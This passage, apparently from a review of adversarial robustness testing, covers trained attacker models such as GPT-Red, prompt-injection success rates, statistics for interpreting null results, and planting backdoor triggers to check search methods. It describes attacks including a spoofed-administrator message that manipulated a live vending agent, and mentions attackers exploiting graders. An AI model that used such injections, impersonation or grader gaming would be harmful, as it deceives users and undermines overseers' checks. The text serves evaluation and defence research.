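Without the third row, a defender could earn full marks by refusing to read anything.

The attacker had to train against varied defenders. In early experiments with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to probe each for its own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

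Training both the attacker and the defender also mattered. An attacker trained alone mainly learned to beat the defender it had practised on. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its attacks.

Self-play also rewards tricks that exploit the grader. In one training task, the defender's instructions banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common. OpenAI later improved the grading in its direct-injection tests to remove ambiguities and make it harder to exploit.

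### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Part of that gap comes from being able to test attacks. When GPT-5.5, which had no red-team training, wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models used the same tools. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. So the training helps beyond what access to the target provides, mostly on harder problems.

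The result reverses the ranking that Nasr and colleagues found in 2025, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Wallace and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Untrained language models in an evolutionary search | A model trained at great expense to attack |
| How the human result was counted | A scenario counted if any participant broke it | Average success of human-written attacks |
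| Automated result | 69% | 84% |
| Human result | 100% | 13% |

The studies counted human successes differently, and that difference alone could reverse the ranking. The automated attacker has clearly improved, but the figures don't show that GPT-Red would beat a large group of people working on the same scenario. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

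GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real agent, using a message with false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks found in a simulation can carry over to a live agent, although the test covered only one system and the simulation closely matched it.

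### How much more robust the models became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An injection is *direct* when the user tries to override the developer's instructions and *indirect* when it is planted. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

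That figure averages attempts of very uneven difficulty. One specialised attacker wrote text that imitated the target model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but GPT-5.6's failure rate of 4.1% is still about 80 times as high as 0.05%.

Wallace and colleagues also held out material to test whether the robustness was general. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's successful attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on every held-out test and reached 89% on the best, so the model had not just memorised its training attacks. Many of the held-out attacks still succeeded, though they were chosen for their strength and grading errors may have lowered the scores a little.

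Later models show further gains. The table gives the share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded. The rates for indirect injection come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) for GPT-5.6, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) for GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, for GPT-6 Astra.

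| Model | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Direct injections almost never work in these tests anymore, but progress on indirect ones is uneven. Their success rate against GPT-6 Astra is about one-eighteenth of the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of the previous generation.

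These rates come from the same line of attackers that OpenAI trains its models to resist. The system card also includes a test by an outside firm, Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Counting 15 attempts instead of one doesn't explain why the drop was so much smaller. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red's rates of 3.77% and 0.21% would become 44% and 3% over 15 attempts, still a fourteenfold drop. The two tests used different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap. Most likely, Astra is more robust, but tests with GPT-Red overstate the improvement against other attackers.

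The training also covered a limited range of attacks. In OpenAI's injection tests, the attacker controls a single message. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. This matches OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra did better on such jailbreaks, and the attackers in that test were quite different from those in its training.

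### When the attacker trains again

GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to attack GPT-5.6. It could revise an attack after seeing GPT-5.6's reply, but its weights were never updated against that model. The 0.05% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a new attacker would do after training against GPT-5.6.

An independent study suggests this can matter a lot. Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, trained an attacker and a target together for three rounds. Both started from Llama 3 8B, and the target had no safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts, the target answered each several times, and Llama Guard 2 marked the answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained the attacker to prefer successful prompts over failed ones, and the target to prefer its safe answers over its unsafe ones.

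The researchers then tested every version of the attacker on every version of the target. The table shows the attack success rates.

| | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original attacker** | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| **Attacker after round 1** | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| **Attacker after round 2** | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
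| **Attacker after round 3** | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The target kept getting better at resisting old attackers, but not at resisting the newest one. The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1% (top row), but when each target faced the attacker from its own round, the rate was 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and finally 74.0%.

GPT-Red's test of GPT-5.6 most resembles the setup behind the 24.9% in the last column, where the final target faced the attacker whose prompts it had just trained on. Training the attacker for one more round raised that figure to 74.0%. OpenAI's models may resist attacks much better, since they are far more capable and trained on a much wider range of tasks. Three rounds on a small model are too few to show whether the attacker would keep its lead. To find out for a current model, a developer would have to train a new attacker against the finished version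 and report its success rate.

Fixed test sets can hide the same problem. On Diao and colleagues' own test prompts, the final target failed 7.0% of the time, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4. On two public test sets, it failed 5.1% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for GPT-4. The final target therefore did better than GPT-4 only on prompts similar to those used in training.

### What robust training costs

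OpenAI says that training on GPT-Red's attacks left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected and that the model did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests. This is plausible because a defender received no reward if it abandoned the user's task. But the paper mentions tests for excessive refusals without giving the results, so outsiders can't check how much the training affected them.

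OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models and handles harmful ones more safely. This shows that a developer can improve both at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because many other things changed between the models.

To keep the target useful, Diao and colleagues mixed in ordinary training data, with 7,000 examples in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two. The attacker's data consisted of about 4,800 pairs of attack prompts per round. They also wrote 300 harmless prompts in the aggressive style of the attacks to check whether the target had learned to refuse prompts because of their tone.

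The filters around a model also affect which requests are refused. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards can interfere with harmless work, although it reports no such effect from the adversarial training. A tester should therefore measure refusals on the complete system as well as on the model alone.

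## What it means when a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds a failure, which anyone can check by sending the same input again and reading the reply. The model may still fail on inputs that the search never proposed or would have reached only with a larger budget, and the judge may have missed a failure. An unsuccessful search therefore gives a bound that holds only for the proposals, budget and judge it used.

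### The rule of three

If a tester draws n inputs at random and sees no failures, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent draws all miss those inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n is above 30, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If a toy model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without writing the forbidden word "purple", its failure rate on such questions is probably below 0.1%.

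The formula assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose the toy model fails on one question in a million, and all of these questions are about mixing red and blue paint. A sample of 3,000 questions will almost certainly miss them, and ordinary users will rarely see the failure, but an attacker who thinks of paint needs only one attempt. The rule of three bounds only the average failure rate over a set of questions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the worst question in the set.

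The sample size n is the number of independent runs, each from a fresh random start, not the number of candidates scored. The 256,000 candidates in a GCG run aren't independent because they all descend from one starting suffix and each depends on earlier choices. If 60 independent runs on the same request all fail, another run with the same settings probably has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, though a different search might still succeed immediately.

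### Repeating a small risk

A failure rate just above zero can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, a rate that OpenAI defines as the average over all attempts on held-out scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure is 39% in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 10,000. But the same average failure rate could come from one scenario in 1,000 that fails half the time, while the other 999 never fail. Ten attempts on that scenario would almost certainly produce a failure, and no number of attempts on the others would produce one.

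| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if all fail 0.05% of the time | Scenarios broken if one in 1,000 fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

A low average success rate can mean that attacks occasionally succeed in many scenarios or that they often succeed in one. In the first case, the developer needs to stop people from making thousands of attempts. In the second, the developer needs to fix that one scenario. The average can't show which case applies, so a test report must also give the number of attempts and successes for each scenario. The Decoder, a technology news site, warned that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a sizable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. That is true of attempts overall, but the successes could be spread over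 many scenarios or confined to a few.

With results for each scenario, a tester can estimate the effect of smaller budgets without running new tests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the formula. If k of M attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts would succeed about 19% of the time. The tester then averages this figure over the scenarios.

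Repeated attempts add evidence only if they differ. Sending one prompt 1,000 times to a model that always picks its most likely token produces 1,000 copies of the same reply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that resending unaltered requests 500 times at this setting hardly raised the success rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. If this ratio is close to zero, the tester has made far fewer real attempts than the query count suggests. In the paper's main tests, it was between 0.97 and 1.00.

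### Predicting what more attempts would find

An attacker may make far more attempts than a tester can, so researchers have tried to predict the result of a large search from a small one.

Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N on 159 HarmBench requests, sending up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time, 100 altered copies 41% and 10,000 copies 78%. The models are now old, but the shape of the curve is still useful. On many of them, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

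−ln(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose a toy attack succeeds on 10% of requests after ten attempts and 30% after 100. The left-hand side falls from 2.30 to 1.20, or by a factor of 0.52. Applying the same factor again predicts 53% after 1,000 attempts and 72% after 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by differences between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. It fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to those chances. From the success rate after n attempts, it predicts the rate after N:

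ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The fitted constant α is small when many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on each attempt, so the share of unbroken requests shrinks slowly as attempts increase. The formula implies this relationship, although one passage in the paper states the reverse. If 60% of requests have been broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the unbroken share should halve from 40% to 20% by 1,000 attempts.

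A simpler method takes each request's measured success rate as its true chance. It therefore treats a null result as proof of safety, predicting that a request that survived 100 attempts will never break, however many attempts follow. Feng and colleagues found that in predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000, the simple method was wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average and SABER by 1.7. For Best-of-N's text alterations on GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the actual rate was 93%, while the simple method predicted 77% and SABER 89%.

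Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that success follows a power law at all. Biroli borrows a *trap model* from the physics of glass, in which a harmful reply has to cross a barrier. Each request has a base height, and each altered version of it adds a random extra height. The chance of a harmful reply is

p = e^−(base + extra/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. With a base of 2 and a temperature of 1, a version with an extra height of 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time, and a lucky one with 0.5 succeeds 8% of the time. This model implies fewer extremely hard requests than SABER's Beta distribution does. As attempts accumulate, the unbroken share therefore falls faster than a power law predicts.

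Those three methods deal with many attempts at the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely the worst of many different queries is to cause a failure. Even a query that has never caused a failure has some small probability of producing a harmful reply, which a tester can compute from token probabilities. The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of queries. For example, if the top 1% of queries reach a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method then shrinks it by another quarter and predicts about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the top 0.01%.

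| Method | Small test | Forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (Hughes and colleagues) | 1,000 attempts per request | 10,000 attempts | Wrong by 4.4 points on average |
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | 100 attempts per request | 1,000 attempts | Wrong by 1.7 points on average |
| Trap model (Biroli) | 100 versions of each request, 300 replies to each | 10,000 versions, one reply to each | Unbroken share wrong by a factor of about 1.2 |
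| Rare behaviours (Jones and colleagues) | 900 queries | 90,000 queries | Within a factor of ten 86% of the time |

The errors often made models look safer than they were. The power law consistently underestimated success rates for models whose final rates were high. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of its 12 tests. In Biroli's tests on two small Qwen models, SABER's distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 when extended to 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, but an error of up to a factor of ten is large when the risk is serious.

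The trap model was more accurate, but fitting it took 30,000 replies per request to predict the outcome of 10,000, so the test supports the theory but doesn't reduce the number of replies needed. Biroli also mostly altered the embeddings instead of the text, with enough noise that a typical request failed on 1–5% of attempts. The results therefore don't show how well the model predicts much rarer failures. On one model, people agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks that the main judge reported. A stricter judge changed the fitted constants, but the forecasts were about as accurate.

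Other researchers had reported that the success rate rises faster at very large search budgets. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once the search has succeeded on every request but the hardest, the rest of the success curve depends only on that request, so a tester shouldn't extrapolate from that part of the curve.

All four forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same source as earlier ones. Biroli excludes searches such as GCG and PAIR, which learn from each attempt, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. The forecasts suit a developer who expects similar traffic, but they can't rule out success by someone who invents a new kind of attack.

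### Checking the search itself

One way to tell a robust model from a weak search is to run the search on a model with a known weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) did this with image classifiers. It slightly modified each defended classifier so that every test image was guaranteed to have an altered version that would fool it. The attack from the original evaluation failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences.

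A tester can plant a *backdoor* in a language model by fine-tuning it to misbehave whenever it reads a secret phrase, called the *trigger*. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when a certain phrase comes first. Before running a search on such a model, the tester should confirm that the trigger works nearly every time and that accuracy without it hasn't changed. The search must then find an input that causes the misbehaviour, without being given the phrase.

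Standard searches can fail this test badly. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 contest whose organisers planted ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Contestants knew the strings and had to recover the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PEZ and GBDA, two of the older gradient methods, scored below 0.06 out of 1 for finding inputs that produced the strings. A null result from either method would therefore have been almost no evidence that such inputs didn't exist.

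Better methods produced the strings far more often, but mostly with inputs that didn't match the planted triggers. Their best score for resemblance to the triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Such inputs are good enough for a red team that wants any input that causes a failure, but not for an auditor who needs to know what someone has hidden in a model.

Finding one planted weakness may only show that it was easy to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors were much harder to detect if the fine-tuning was more or less intense than usual. A tester should therefore plant several weaknesses of different strengths. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, released a ready-made set of models with backdoors that work on any prompt. Including clean models, as the tests in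 the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) do, also reveals false alarms.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist written mainly for image classifiers, recommends the even simpler check of attacking a similar model without the defence. If the search fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

The tester should also keep raising the budget until the success rate levels off. Even then, the rate may have levelled off because the search has no new attacks to try. One attack in He and colleagues' comparison consists of eight handwritten templates, so its success rate cannot rise after eight attempts. The overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking the same model took up to five times as much computation for some kinds as for others.

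A second, different kind of search covers some inputs that the first can't reach. For example, Qwen3 4B looked far safer under GCG's short runs than under PAIR. The tester should combine such results request by request. If two searches each break 40 of 100 requests, and ten of those requests are the same, the model has failed on 70.

Human testers can also search for attacks, and in Nasr and colleagues' tests they broke every scenario, including those the program missed. Developers still sponsor this work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a contest with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the will to attack the strongest models, because testing agents takes more technical expertise. A null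 result from human testers therefore depends on who took part.

Even a careful null result applies only to the version tested. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked an open model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. Handwritten templates succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example replies, on 67% after the next stage, and on 90% after the last.

### What formal guarantees can cover

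Nasr and colleagues point out that tests can't prove a defence robust. The strongest evidence a test can provide is that a determined attempt to break the defence failed. A formal guarantee is stronger because it covers every attacker within stated limits. In cryptography, the limit is often an amount of computation beyond any real attacker's reach. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't provide that kind of security.

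The most direct way to prove that no text attack exists is to test every permitted input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token suffixes. A tester could check all of them for a single request to a small model that always picks its most likely token. Adding a third token raises the number of suffixes to 125 trillion.

A filter can cover longer suffixes without listing them. Suppose it always flags a certain harmful request. The system runs the filter on each message, then on copies with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It blocks the message if the filter flags any copy. No suffix of up to 20 tokens can then get that request through, because one of the copies is the request itself. But a rewording that the filter misses can still get through. The 21 checks also give the filter more chances to block harmless messages. If each check had an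 independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 19% of harmless messages.

A guarantee can also cover the output. If a program deletes the word "purple" from every reply, no user will ever see that word, whatever the input. This guarantee is possible because the rule is exact, but it doesn't stop a reply from saying "the colour of plums". Harmful advice has no such exact definition. Limits on actions are easier to prove. If an agent can't send email, no prompt injection can make it leak a file by email, though it might leak the file in another way.

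### Judging a test report

These questions help a reader judge a report of few or no failures:

1. What counted as a failure, and how often was the judge wrong? People should have read a sample that included replies the judge passed as harmless.
2. Which model version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings did the testers use? A later version needs a new test.
3. What could the search change, and what could it see? A real attacker may control more of the input or read more of the output.
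4. How many independent runs did each scenario get, and how large was each run? The report should count replies, candidate evaluations and total computation separately.
5. How many attempts succeeded on each scenario? An average alone can't show whether failures are widespread or concentrated.
6. If there were no failures, what upper limit does the report give? It should say what n counts and how the testers drew the inputs.
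7. Had the success rate levelled off when the budget ran out, and was the search still producing new kinds of input?
8. Did the same search find a planted weakness or break a similar model without the defence?
9. Did the testers redesign the search for this system's defences and run a second kind of search? The report should also say whether skilled people tried.
10. Does the conclusion match the test? "GCG and TAP found no failures on these 200 requests within this budget" is a result, but "the model is secure against jailbreaks" goes beyond what any search can show.
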